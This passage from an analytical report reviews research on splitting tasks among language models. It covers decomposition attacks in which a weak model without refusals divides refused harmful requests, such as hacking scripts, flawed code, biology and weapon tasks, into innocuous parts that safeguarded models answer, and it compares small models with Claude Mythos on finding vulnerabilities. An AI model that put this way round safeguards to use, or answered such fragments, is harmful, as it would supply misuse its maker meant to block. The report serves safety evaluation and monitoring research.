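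Press and colleagues also found that having the model ask and answer its own follow-up questions raised scores by a few percentage points. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Dziri and colleagues, became a standard reference for two related weaknesses: accuracy that falls as a single answer gets longer, and trouble multiplying large numbers.

Those findings concern models working through a problem in one go. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) instead gave each step to a separate model call. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks, but their performance fell sharply with more.

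The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which was small and cheap even then. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning. It repeated each call until one answer led every other by three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

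Voting to a fixed lead is more efficient than taking a majority of a fixed number. If there is one wrong alternative, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For a million moves at 99% accuracy each, requiring a lead of three votes would give only about a 34% chance of a perfect run, while a lead of four would give about 99%. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that, at the prices of the more expensive reasoning models, even a model that made no mistakes would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini with voting.

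The result is impressive evidence that small models can carry out a long plan, but the researchers divided the task into steps themselves and put the strategy in every prompt. A model could probably have supplied the strategy, since it is the one models most often suggest for this puzzle. The mistakes were also close to independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times.

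*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested a puzzle without that advantage, Checkers Jumping, in which two equal blocks of pieces on a single row swap places by sliding and jumping. It also supplied the best strategy and asked for one move at a time. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the small reasoning model o4-mini erred at most 8% of the time on any move. On Checkers Jumping with 12 or more pieces a side, it got most moves right almost every time but got a few wrong more than half the time.

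At those few moves the votes converged on the wrong answer, and no later step could undo it. Handling one move at a time stopped working reliably beyond 11 pieces a side, a size at which the whole puzzle takes 143 moves. The number of steps is a poor guide to whether dividing a task will work, since a few hard steps caused more trouble than a million easy ones.

The hard moves differed considerably among o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and the two Chinese models in the comparison, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that pooling models could help. If three models each fail at different moves, two of them will be right wherever the third is wrong. How often this happens probably depends on the task, since the strong judges shared many errors, as did the models answering legal questions.

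### Teams of agents and single agents

In the puzzles, every step had one right answer and the plan was known, but neither is usually true of real work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, examined more realistic tasks. It compared a single agent (a model that works through a task in a loop and uses tools) with four designs for teams of agents, across 260 combinations of model, design and test. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

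The teams did best on questions for an entry-level financial analyst. Single agents scored 34.9% on average, and teams with a lead agent scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. In one example, three agents worked without waiting for each other. One read regulatory news, another read company filings and the third assessed the effect on operations, and then the lead agent combined their findings.

On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every team design did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the recipe took only a moment to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents' messages to each other used up budget they needed for thinking. Across all six tests, the average effect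 of using a team was −0.3%, although the effects on individual tests included these very large differences.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent scored above roughly 45%. This is compatible with the recovery argument, which concerns tasks that permitted models do badly. On a task that divides well, a weak model may gain more from a team than a strong one does, which would narrow the gap between them.

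Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason why teams often disappoint. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that team members write from C. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material they came from:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

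Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A summary of C can preserve or lose relevant information, but it can't add any. This limit assumes an ideal reader of C, and real models read long or cluttered material badly. A team of models can therefore outperform a single model by filtering that material. It can also do so by using more computation for reasoning.

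Tran and Kiela tested five team designs on questions that require linking several facts, giving teams and single agents the same number of thinking tokens. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every token budget except the smallest.

Someone trying to recover a restricted capability can use more computing than a single agent would, but the extra computing doesn't always help. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) had one small model act as a team of planner, worker and critic on simulated household tasks. The team succeeded on 76.9% of tasks and a single agent on 75.4%, a difference well within chance, and the team made 1.8 times as many calls. Even when the researchers allowed the team two to three times the computing without counting it against the team, it only tied. The planner and critic had the same abilities as the worker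 and added little to what it would have done alone.

These studies mostly compare a model with a team of its equals. To recover a restricted capability, a team of weaker models would have to match a stronger one. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* with two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large. In the team, the small model planned the work and could call on three helpers, also small models, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The team was compared with each model working alone with direct access to the same tools. In the scores below, the planner or single model reasoned before acting.

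| Test | Small model alone | Team of small models | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue (questions with linked facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team caught up with the larger model or came close on four of the five tests, but dividing the work seems to have had little to do with it. On GAIA, the small model alone was only two tasks behind out of 165. On AIME, where the team won by six problems out of 60, the planner never called a helper. It worked alone, using a running record of its plan and results. Without that record, the score fell to 36.7%. The mathematics result supports the idea that good organisation can make a small model perform like a larger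 one.

Żywot and colleagues concluded that the planner matters most. With a small planner that reasoned first, helpers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters gave almost identical GAIA scores. Kim and colleagues found the reverse on a web research test, where strong workers under a weak lead agent did better than weak workers under a strong one. The results may differ because the helpers in the first study did one search or ran one piece of code at a time, whereas the workers in the second investigated over many turns. If so, the strongest model should have the role that requires the most judgement, and a team of weak models has no strong model to fill it.

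### What resists division

A step that is easy with the whole task in view can be hard for someone who sees only part of it. *The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) compared a single AI agent that checked 300 artificial credit memos against six requirements with a team of three agents that checked two requirements each. On three of the four models tested, the teams caught more of the errors that came with a plausible explanation, by 8 to 10 percentage points, but they raised more false alarms on all four. When missed errors and false alarms were weighted equally, the teams' accuracy differed from the single agent's by at most 2 points, and the teams used more than twice as many tokens.

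Liu read the false alarms from the team that used Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most came from the agent that checked whether every statement of the applicant's income matched. It objected to a sentence that added a housing allowance to the monthly income. That sentence fell under a different requirement, which this agent had never seen. The single agent, which had seen both requirements, did not make the mistake.

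Showing each agent the other agents' requirements reduced the false alarms on both Claude models. This fix is easy when someone knows what is missing. For a restricted task, though, the context that helps a model do its part can also help a classifier identify what the part is for.

A flawed plan is harder to fix than a mistake in carrying one out. Meyerson and colleagues tested only how well models carry out a plan and left planning for later work. Someone trying to find out why a church organ goes out of tune every winter could ask a hundred questions about the pipes and get a hundred correct answers without ever asking about the temperature of the building. Checking those answers more carefully would not reveal the missing question.

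The user could ask several models for a plan and take the most common one, but voting only works if the right plan is more common than any wrong one. When the plan needs expertise that the models lack, the most common plan is likely to be the one that sounds sensible to a non-expert. A user without that expertise can't easily recognise a better one.

Other tasks have parts whose errors show up only when the parts are combined. Suppose a program has ten parts, each with two plausible versions, and only one combination works. If the user can test each part separately, 20 tests are enough. If the user can test only the finished program, they may have to try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With 20 parts, the figures are 40 tests and more than a million combinations. Dividing a task into small parts makes it manageable only when the user can tell early that a part is wrong.

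### Whether better orchestration will remove these obstacles

Meyerson and colleagues are optimistic and see extreme division as an alternative to building ever more capable models. They consider it an open question whether any important tasks can't be divided. In preliminary experiments, they had models divide problems as well as solve them. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the pieces were small enough to solve. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, one of the model weaknesses associated with *Faith and Fate*.

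Pushkin and Abbé also partly overcame the obstacle they had found. When o4-mini's votes on a move disagreed, their system had it work out the next eight moves before committing to a move. A bad move sometimes led to a contradiction a few moves later, which gave the model a chance to correct it. This extended the model's range from 11 pieces a side to 13, or from 143 moves to 195. The general idea of exposing errors early enough to fix them, instead of only at the end, could apply to many kinds of work.

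In Żywot and colleagues' tests on GAIA, a larger model scored about the same as a small one when both led teams of helpers. The larger model's team, in which every agent reasoned first, scored between 21.2% and 23.6%, similar to the small model's team, possibly because both failed on the same difficult tasks. These results are evidence against one reply, that the gap between strong and weak models might stay the same because strong models can use better orchestration too.

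A more serious limit is that these successes depend on being able to detect errors. The puzzles and multiplication both have exact answers that can be compared. Aksu proves that a check which accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing, however many times the user applies it. He also proves that, averaged over all possible kinds of problem, no way of dividing the work beats the original solver. Every gain comes from a division that suits the particular problem, and someone has to know enough about the problem to find that division.

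Some gains that look like better orchestration come from improvements in the models themselves. In the system Żywot and colleagues tested, letting the planner reason before it acted raised the GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0% and the AIME score from 20% to 55%, with the same helpers and tools. If small models learn to plan difficult work, they will be able to divide more tasks. But a model that can plan the work may soon be able to do the hard parts too, leaving the user little need to divide it.

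## Experiments that split a refused task between models

Models that refuse a dangerous request will often answer pieces of it, and since 2024 researchers have measured how much a user can gain this way. In most of their experiments, a weak model that doesn't refuse plans the work and combines the results, while a strong model with safeguards answers the parts. These experiments test the second premise, that permitted models can do the planning, the combining and every part, and the third, that no model refuses a part the user needs. They are a poorer test of the strict claim that weaker models alone are enough, because a strong model answers the parts.

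### Weak planners with strong helpers

This line of research goes back to a 2024 paper by Jones and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Their largest experiment used 300 requests for a program with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers themselves chose how to split the work, giving the harmless programming to a Claude 3 model and the rest to a weaker open-weight model. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded on 42.7% of the requests. Alone, Llama succeeded on 2.0%, and Opus succeeded on none because it nearly always refused.

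That pair gained more than any other. In another experiment, which used 130 requests for hacking scripts, the weak model also had to do the planning. The open-weight Mixtral 8x7B succeeded on 10.8% of the requests alone and 21.5% with help from Opus. One would expect a smaller gain when a weak model has to divide the task itself, but the tasks also differed between the two experiments.

A weak model's failures are informative only if the questions are hard, and those in many safety tests are not. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) therefore generated thousands of new questions and kept about 1%. The main set had 50 multiple-choice questions in biology that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, wrote sub-questions for each one, a strong model answered them, and Qwen2.5-7B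 then picked the final answer. (The definition of uplift discussed above comes from an earlier version of this paper, which had a slightly different title.)

Alone, the small model did about as well as guessing, which gives 25% on four options. GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly because it refused almost everything. When GPT-5 answered the small model's sub-questions, the pair scored 45.3%, or 50.6% once the researchers had trained the small model to write better ones. The paper puts the gain from a strong model's answers at nearly 50%, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. The pair's best score is 49 points above GPT-5's but only about 26 points above guessing. GPT-4o refused less, and with the trained small model it reached 74.0%, which is 49 points above guessing.

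On an older set of questions that strong models answer without refusing, Brown and colleagues got lower scores with decomposition than by asking directly, so splitting the questions did not itself make them easier. The gain on the refused questions came from the strong model's knowledge, and decomposition was an inefficient way to get it.

Larger open-weight models depended less on that knowledge. On the same biology questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Even its score alone was well above the small planner's score with GPT-5. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5. The questions had been selected using small models, which found them hard, but someone who could run a larger open-weight model would have had little reason to involve GPT-5.

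The same problem affects a later experiment with agents. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) mainly propose a monitor that works across accounts, but they first had to build an attack to test it on. They used ten hard tasks from Cybench, a set of security exercises that involve finding a hidden string. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b planned the work and combined the results, while GPT-5.2 subagents did the parts. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the tasks. It solved 36.7% to 40.0% when directing up to ten subagents, but only 20% with up to twenty.

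Another open-weight model, GLM-5, solved 90% of these tasks alone. The experiment is good evidence that a model can direct work it cannot do itself, but a user who wanted the answers could have downloaded GLM-5 instead of splitting the tasks between models.

On a partly different set of 12 exercises, each run three times, GPT-5.2 alone succeeded in 44.4% of runs. When gpt-oss-120b directed it, the success rate ranged from 27.8% to 63.9%, depending on how the two models worked together. The best result is unusual because the pair outperformed its stronger member, which the 2026 paper attributes to the division itself. The difference is 23 successful runs against 16, so two or three exercises could account for it.

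Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in the Microsoft study *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, took more care over the baseline. They counted a cybersecurity task only if the strong model could solve it within three attempts, the same model refused it under a stricter policy, and the weak planner failed it in three attempts with the same supporting software but no strong model to consult. Every success therefore required something the weak model had lacked. The planner put questions to the strong model without revealing the whole task, then assembled the solution itself. BountyBench, the second test in the table, uses flaws in real software projects.

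| Planner | Test | Recovered with GPT-5.5 | Recovered with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Cybench | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Cybench | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemma-4-31B | BountyBench | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | BountyBench | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |

The smaller Gemma failed more tasks alone, so it had more to gain, but it recovered fewer of them with the same helpers. Muse-Glimmer recovered none. A strong model's answers help little if the planner can't produce the right questions or apply the replies, so the second premise can fail even when every part of the task has a good answer.

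The strong models solved these exercises under their normal safeguards and refused only when Russinovich and colleagues told them to. The results therefore show how much of a withheld ability can be recovered despite an instruction to refuse, but not how well a company's classifiers would have prevented it.

### How often models refuse the parts

The strongest support for the third premise comes from tests built from office work. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and a chat system. GPT-4o split each task, usually into about six parts. In each run, one of the seven agents tested did all the parts, with its memory cleared after each. The results didn't need to be joined, because each part's changes stayed in the simulated workplace for the next part to use. The baseline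 was the same agent given the whole task at once.

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. When given the tasks in parts, the agents refused at least one part in only 5.5% to 16.6% of the tasks and completed 42.7% to 68.3%. If refusals of different parts were independent, that would mean a refusal rate of roughly 1% to 3% per part.

Refusals were far more common with Brown and colleagues' biology questions than with the office tasks. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the sub-questions, though that was still far more than the roughly 1% of whole questions it answered. The higher refusal rate is probably due to the subject, since part of a question about a dangerous subject tends to be about that subject too, while part of an office task is often ordinary office work. It would be a mistake to apply the refusal rate from one field to another.

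Divided tasks in DecompBench also failed mainly because agents tried and couldn't do what was asked, rather than because they refused. These failures made up 67.9% to 97.2% of the total, depending on the agent. For these tasks, the second premise was a bigger obstacle than the third.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) isolated the effect of hiding the whole task from the model. Experts divided two harmful projects, one involving phishing and the other an incendiary weapon, into parts. Each of nine models then did all the parts, software passed on any results that later parts needed, and an AI judge scored the collected output. Over 1,080 runs in total, the average success rate was 18.7% when the model received all the parts in one prompt, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session.

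The model and the parts were the same in all three conditions, so extra ability can't explain the increase. It shows how much ability the models withheld when the purpose of the work was visible. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when each part had its own session.

Two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, did not succeed meaningfully more often in fresh sessions. Isak and Dressman suspect that these models have a different balance between ability and caution on the two projects. They ran each model 20 times per project and condition, which they consider too few runs to rank the models. Even in fresh sessions, more than 60% of runs failed, although a run needed to meet only half of the items on a checklist to count as a success. Someone who needed a complete result would have succeeded less often.

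### When the answers don't fit together

Even when a model answers every part of a task, the combined answers may not work. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, because they needed divisible tasks for a study of monitoring. They wrote 500 artificial cybersecurity programming tasks, used nine for development and screened the other 491.

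The experiment required two commercial models to refuse the whole task, and a version of the open-weight Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that does not refuse requests to fail at it alone. That Qwen model then wrote a plan, a service with safeguards answered each part in a single attempt, and the Qwen model combined the results. Software tests checked every part and then the assembled program.

The commercial models had refused all 491 tasks, and Qwen had produced a valid plan for each. Of these tasks, 262 (53%) passed. The other 229 failed because a returned part didn't work or because the parts didn't work together.

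Each task had two to six parts. For a task with four parts, an overall success rate of 53% corresponds to about 85% for each part, if failures are independent and joining the parts adds no further failures. The success rates multiply as they do in long addition, but here there are fewer steps and each is more likely to fail.

The 53% success rate could be too low or too high as a guide to other tasks. Each task got only one plan and one attempt, and retries would presumably have turned some of the failures into successes. But the tasks were also designed to be unusually easy to divide. Each came with a list of required outputs and a separate test for every one, so the plan only had to request them in turn. Real projects seldom come with such a list, so the 53% doesn't measure what share of dangerous work can be divided.

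### How reliable the scores are

Sun and colleagues could test their programs by running them, and a Cybench exercise has one right answer, but most of the other scores depend at least partly on an AI system's judgment. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write the programming tasks and GPT-4 judge the results. Hiring experts to label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers had trouble telling whether the code was correct without an AI's help.

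They argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large to result from the judge's errors. That seems right, since the judge would have to score pairs far more leniently than single models. They also got a similar result without an AI judge, in an experiment with explicit images that they labelled by hand without knowing which models had made them. On scenes in unrealistic settings, a strong and a weak image generator together succeeded 30% of the time, while neither exceeded 2% alone.

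Smaller differences in DecompBench's results deserve more suspicion because GPT-4o wrote the task descriptions, planned the divisions and helped judge about a quarter of the individual checks. Software decided the rest. A human reviewer agreed with GPT-4o's judgements on 91% of a sample of 150.

The biology quiz has a different weakness. Its "correct" answers were those on which several strong models agreed, with no expert answers for comparison. Strong models share many of their mistakes, as the panels of AI judges showed, so some of these answers may be wrong. The quiz was also multiple choice, whereas someone doing laboratory work has no list of options, and knowing a fact is a small part of carrying out a procedure. Brown and colleagues also wrote 15 cybersecurity questions, on which the gains were smaller, partly because models refused fewer of them to begin with.

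Researchers use such substitutes because the tasks that models do refuse are often hard to score and dangerous to carry out for real. A leading test of dangerous knowledge was also of little use for studying refusals, because in the same paper Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of its questions. The best-checked results come from security exercises, which are practice puzzles that a company might not want to block.

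The exact percentages are also unlikely to hold for current products, because the experiments used older models. The open-weight language models that Jones and colleagues used date from 2023. The newest models in any of the experiments are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so none of the results covers Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 generation. The finding that models answer parts of a task they refuse as a whole is more likely to hold, because it has appeared in experiments with several generations of models from competing companies.

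### Weaker models without a strong one

No published experiment appears to fully test the strict claim, in which weaker models do all the work on a refused task. Such a test needs all three scores in the formula for the performance gap recovered, and several studies have only one or two.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this report's question in its choice of models. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without refusals split each of 600 harmful requests into five questions and combined the answers. The experiment varied only the model that answered the questions, from tiny open-weight models to GPT-5.2, and four AI judges compared the results in pairs. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger answering models could give more useful results. DeepSeek's chat model did comparatively badly, probably because it refused 11% of the questions.

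So some of the combinations in this experiment consisted entirely of small open-weight models. But the judges ranked combinations against each other, so their rankings don't show whether any combination beat its planner working alone or came close to an unrestricted strong model.

Liao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect better answering models to help. Let R be the chance that the joined answers add up to something forbidden when a real model answers k questions. Let R* be the same chance for an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly. They prove that

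|R − R*| ≤ √(½ (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ))

where Δᵢ measures how far the real model's answers to question i are from the ideal model's. As a model improves, the Δs shrink and R is forced closer to R*. If the training data contain the scattered pieces of a dangerous procedure, R* may be high.

The bound is very loose for answers of ordinary length because Δ adds up over every token. For five answers of 500 tokens each, an average discrepancy of 0.01 per token gives a limit of about 3.5, but two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The theorem therefore suggests the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate how much a better model would add.

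More direct evidence comes from control experiments in which one weak model did every job. The table compares the results with those from the same model working alone and from a strong model answering the parts.

| Task | Weak model | Alone | In every role | With a strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs (Jones and colleagues) | Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Flawed programs | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% (Claude 3 Opus) |
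| Flawed programs | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 8.5% | 21.5% (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Biology quiz (Brown and colleagues, 2025) | Qwen2.5-7B | About 25% | 28–33% | 45.3% (GPT-5) |

Dividing the work among copies of one weak model raised scores by a few points at most and often lowered them. This agrees with research on harmless tasks, where a small model acting as planner, worker and critic did no better than a single agent. These models were weak even for their time, though, and they followed fixed plans with no way to check the parts.

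Combining different weaker models looks more promising. In the experiment with flawed programs, replacing Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in that family, lowered Llama 2 70B's result only from 42.7% to 39.0%. A small model could evidently supply most of what Llama lacked. But Haiku had refused these requests when given them whole, so its own score does not show how many of the programs it was able to write. It might have been able to write all of them without help.

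The hacking scripts are slightly more informative because Haiku refused less often. Mixtral and Haiku together succeeded on 23 of the 130 requests. Mixtral alone succeeded on 14, and so did Haiku when it did every part itself. The difference of nine could still be due to chance.

DecompBench may contain the best hint in favour of the strict claim. GPT-5-mini completed more of the divided tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed more than Claude Opus 5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records and concluded that the larger models had overthought simple instructions. The planner, GPT-4o, was also well behind the best models by then. A combination of non-frontier models therefore carried out a large share of the tasks from beginning to end.

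It is unclear whether those tasks needed a frontier model. The small models refused nearly all of them when given them whole, so the low baseline again mostly measures refusal. The researchers also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed, which attempted every task and completed none. This shows that a very weak model can't do the tasks, but not whether GPT-5-mini, which is much more capable, could.

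The results for the seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, can be roughly corrected for refusals. It refused only 23.8% of the whole tasks and completed 15.7%. If the refused tasks were no harder than the others, it would have completed about 21% had it never refused. With GPT-4o's plans it completed 32.0%, so some of the gain seems to reflect greater ability, from better planning or smaller pieces, and not just fewer refusals. The score of a frontier model that didn't refuse the same tasks is unknown, so there is no way to calculate how much of the gap the pair closed.

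The Microsoft study has a similar result in biology, where software that organised the work helped a weak model more than consulting a strong one did. An AI judge scored Gemma-4-31B's answers to eight harmful scenarios out of 100. The model averaged 62.3 when asked directly and 75.3 with software that kept track of its plan and results. Adding access to GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3 raised the average to 83.1, so about 13 of the 21 points gained came without help from a stronger model. The exact split is uncertain because there were only eight scenarios and scores varied by 9 to 13 points around each average. The strong models' safeguards also prevented Russinovich and colleagues from measuring what those models could do without restrictions.

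Small models seem to benefit from this kind of support in security work too. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) reports that open-weight models small enough to run locally can carry out more sophisticated attacks in practice exercises when they have a well-designed framework around them. These experiments show that good organisation can get more out of a weak model, but none shows that it gets as much as the restricted model would provide.

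## Whether small models reproduced Claude Mythos's security findings

Most of the experiments on refused tasks had no score for the restricted model. Claude Mythos Preview allows a better comparison because Anthropic named some of the software flaws the model had found, so outsiders could check whether cheaper models would find them too. Within ten days of the announcement, three security companies had tried. Two concluded that public models could do much of the same work, and the third that they mostly could not.

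### What Anthropic claimed

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The two examples that outsiders tested most were a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would misuse them. It wanted defenders to fix important software first, and did not plan to make the model generally available.

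*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the search. The model first ranked a project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies of the model then each examined a different file, starting with the highest-ranked, and could run the program to check whether a suspected flaw was real. A final copy reviewed the reports. On OpenBSD, about a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total and yielded the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

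Anthropic's own search was therefore a decomposition, with copies of the restricted model doing every part. Could cheaper models have done the same parts?

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged from the start that current public models were extremely competent at finding flaws, and reported that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found serious ones almost everywhere they looked. Mythos Preview was further ahead at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave this ability as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

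Some observers suspected that Anthropic had other motives for holding the model back. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* relays a Financial Times report that the company was waiting until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Outsiders could also check little, because Anthropic could not describe the more than 99% of flaws that developers had not yet fixed. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public did not know how often the model had flagged sound code as faulty.

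### Recognition, search and completion

The dispute turns on three abilities that the word "finding" tends to blur:

- Recognition is saying what is wrong with a passage of code that someone else has selected.
- Search is locating that passage in a large codebase without knowing that it is there.
- Completion is carrying a long operation through to the end, such as turning a flaw into a working exploit or taking over a simulated network.

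Recognizing a vulnerability in a given function is a different task from finding it in a whole codebase, even though the search also ends with reading that function. The kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system has about 7.5 million lines of code, so a person who gives a model the right function has already done most of the search.

All three companies that ran tests sell security products, and each result suited its business. AISLE and Vidoc Security argued that the system built around a model matters more than the model, and both sell such systems. Semgrep, whose products scan code, found that models did better when conventional software first picked out the interesting places in the code. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells Claude Mythos. These interests don't make the results wrong, and AISLE and Semgrep published enough detail for others to check their main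 claims.

### Models that were shown the right function

AISLE published its test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* on the day of Anthropic's announcement. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, showed eight models the functions that contained the two flaws, with some explanation of each function's context. Each model answered once, without tools. Most were open-weight, and the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

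All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, wrongly reported that the OpenBSD code was sound.

The models' ranking also changed from task to task, which Fort calls a "jagged" frontier. On a short piece of code that looks faulty but isn't, GPT-OSS-20b gave the right answer, but GPT-OSS-120b and several much larger commercial models did not.

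Fort acknowledged that the prompts sometimes hinted at the kind of behaviour to consider, and he described the scores as an upper bound on what the models would achieve searching without help. He argued, though, that a well-designed system would supply short passages of this kind automatically.

Two days later, after a reader's objection, Fort ran another test on six of the models. He showed each the faulty FreeBSD function three times and the repaired version three times. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs.

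A model that reports a flaw in all faulty code has a perfect detection score, but its reports provide very little information if it also reports a flaw in two-thirds of sound code. By the odds rule for imperfect checks, each report multiplies the odds of a real flaw by only 1.5. If one function in a thousand were faulty, the model would raise about 666 false alarms for each real flaw. It would probably raise fewer on ordinary code, which looks less like a known flaw than a repaired function does.

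### Models that were shown the right file

A week later, Vidoc Security came closer to Anthropic's procedure. *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both strong public models rather than small ones, on already-fixed flaws from five projects. Vidoc chose the file, the model divided it into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk and could consult other files. Vidoc ran each model three times per case.

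Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both identified the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also identified the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. On FFmpeg, which processes video, and wolfSSL, another cryptography library, both models produced relevant leads but missed the flaw. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc did not attempt Anthropic's FreeBSD exploit and did not report how many false alarms the agents raised on the other chunks.

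Three days later, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported nearly the opposite. Semgrep tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with eight runs per model in each condition. When the models received the whole file, none of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding. In three runs, the model named the right function as its main finding, and in another 18 it mentioned that function but gave a different main finding.

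The results improved when Semgrep supplied only the relevant function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified the general nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Opus 4.6 explained it completely in one of eight runs, Gemini missed it in all eight, and DeepSeek R1 once described every element of it but then concluded that the code was safe.

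Vidoc and Semgrep tested two of the same models on the same two flaws, so their results can be compared. For Semgrep, the table counts runs in which the model named the right function as its main finding and explained at least part of the flaw. Vidoc was stricter about the explanation and required the model to identify the underlying flaw.

| What the model received | Model | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
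|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file at once (Semgrep) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Whole file at once (Semgrep) | GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| File divided by the model (Vidoc) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| File divided by the model (Vidoc) | GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Relevant function only (Semgrep) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Relevant function only (Semgrep) | GPT-5.4 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

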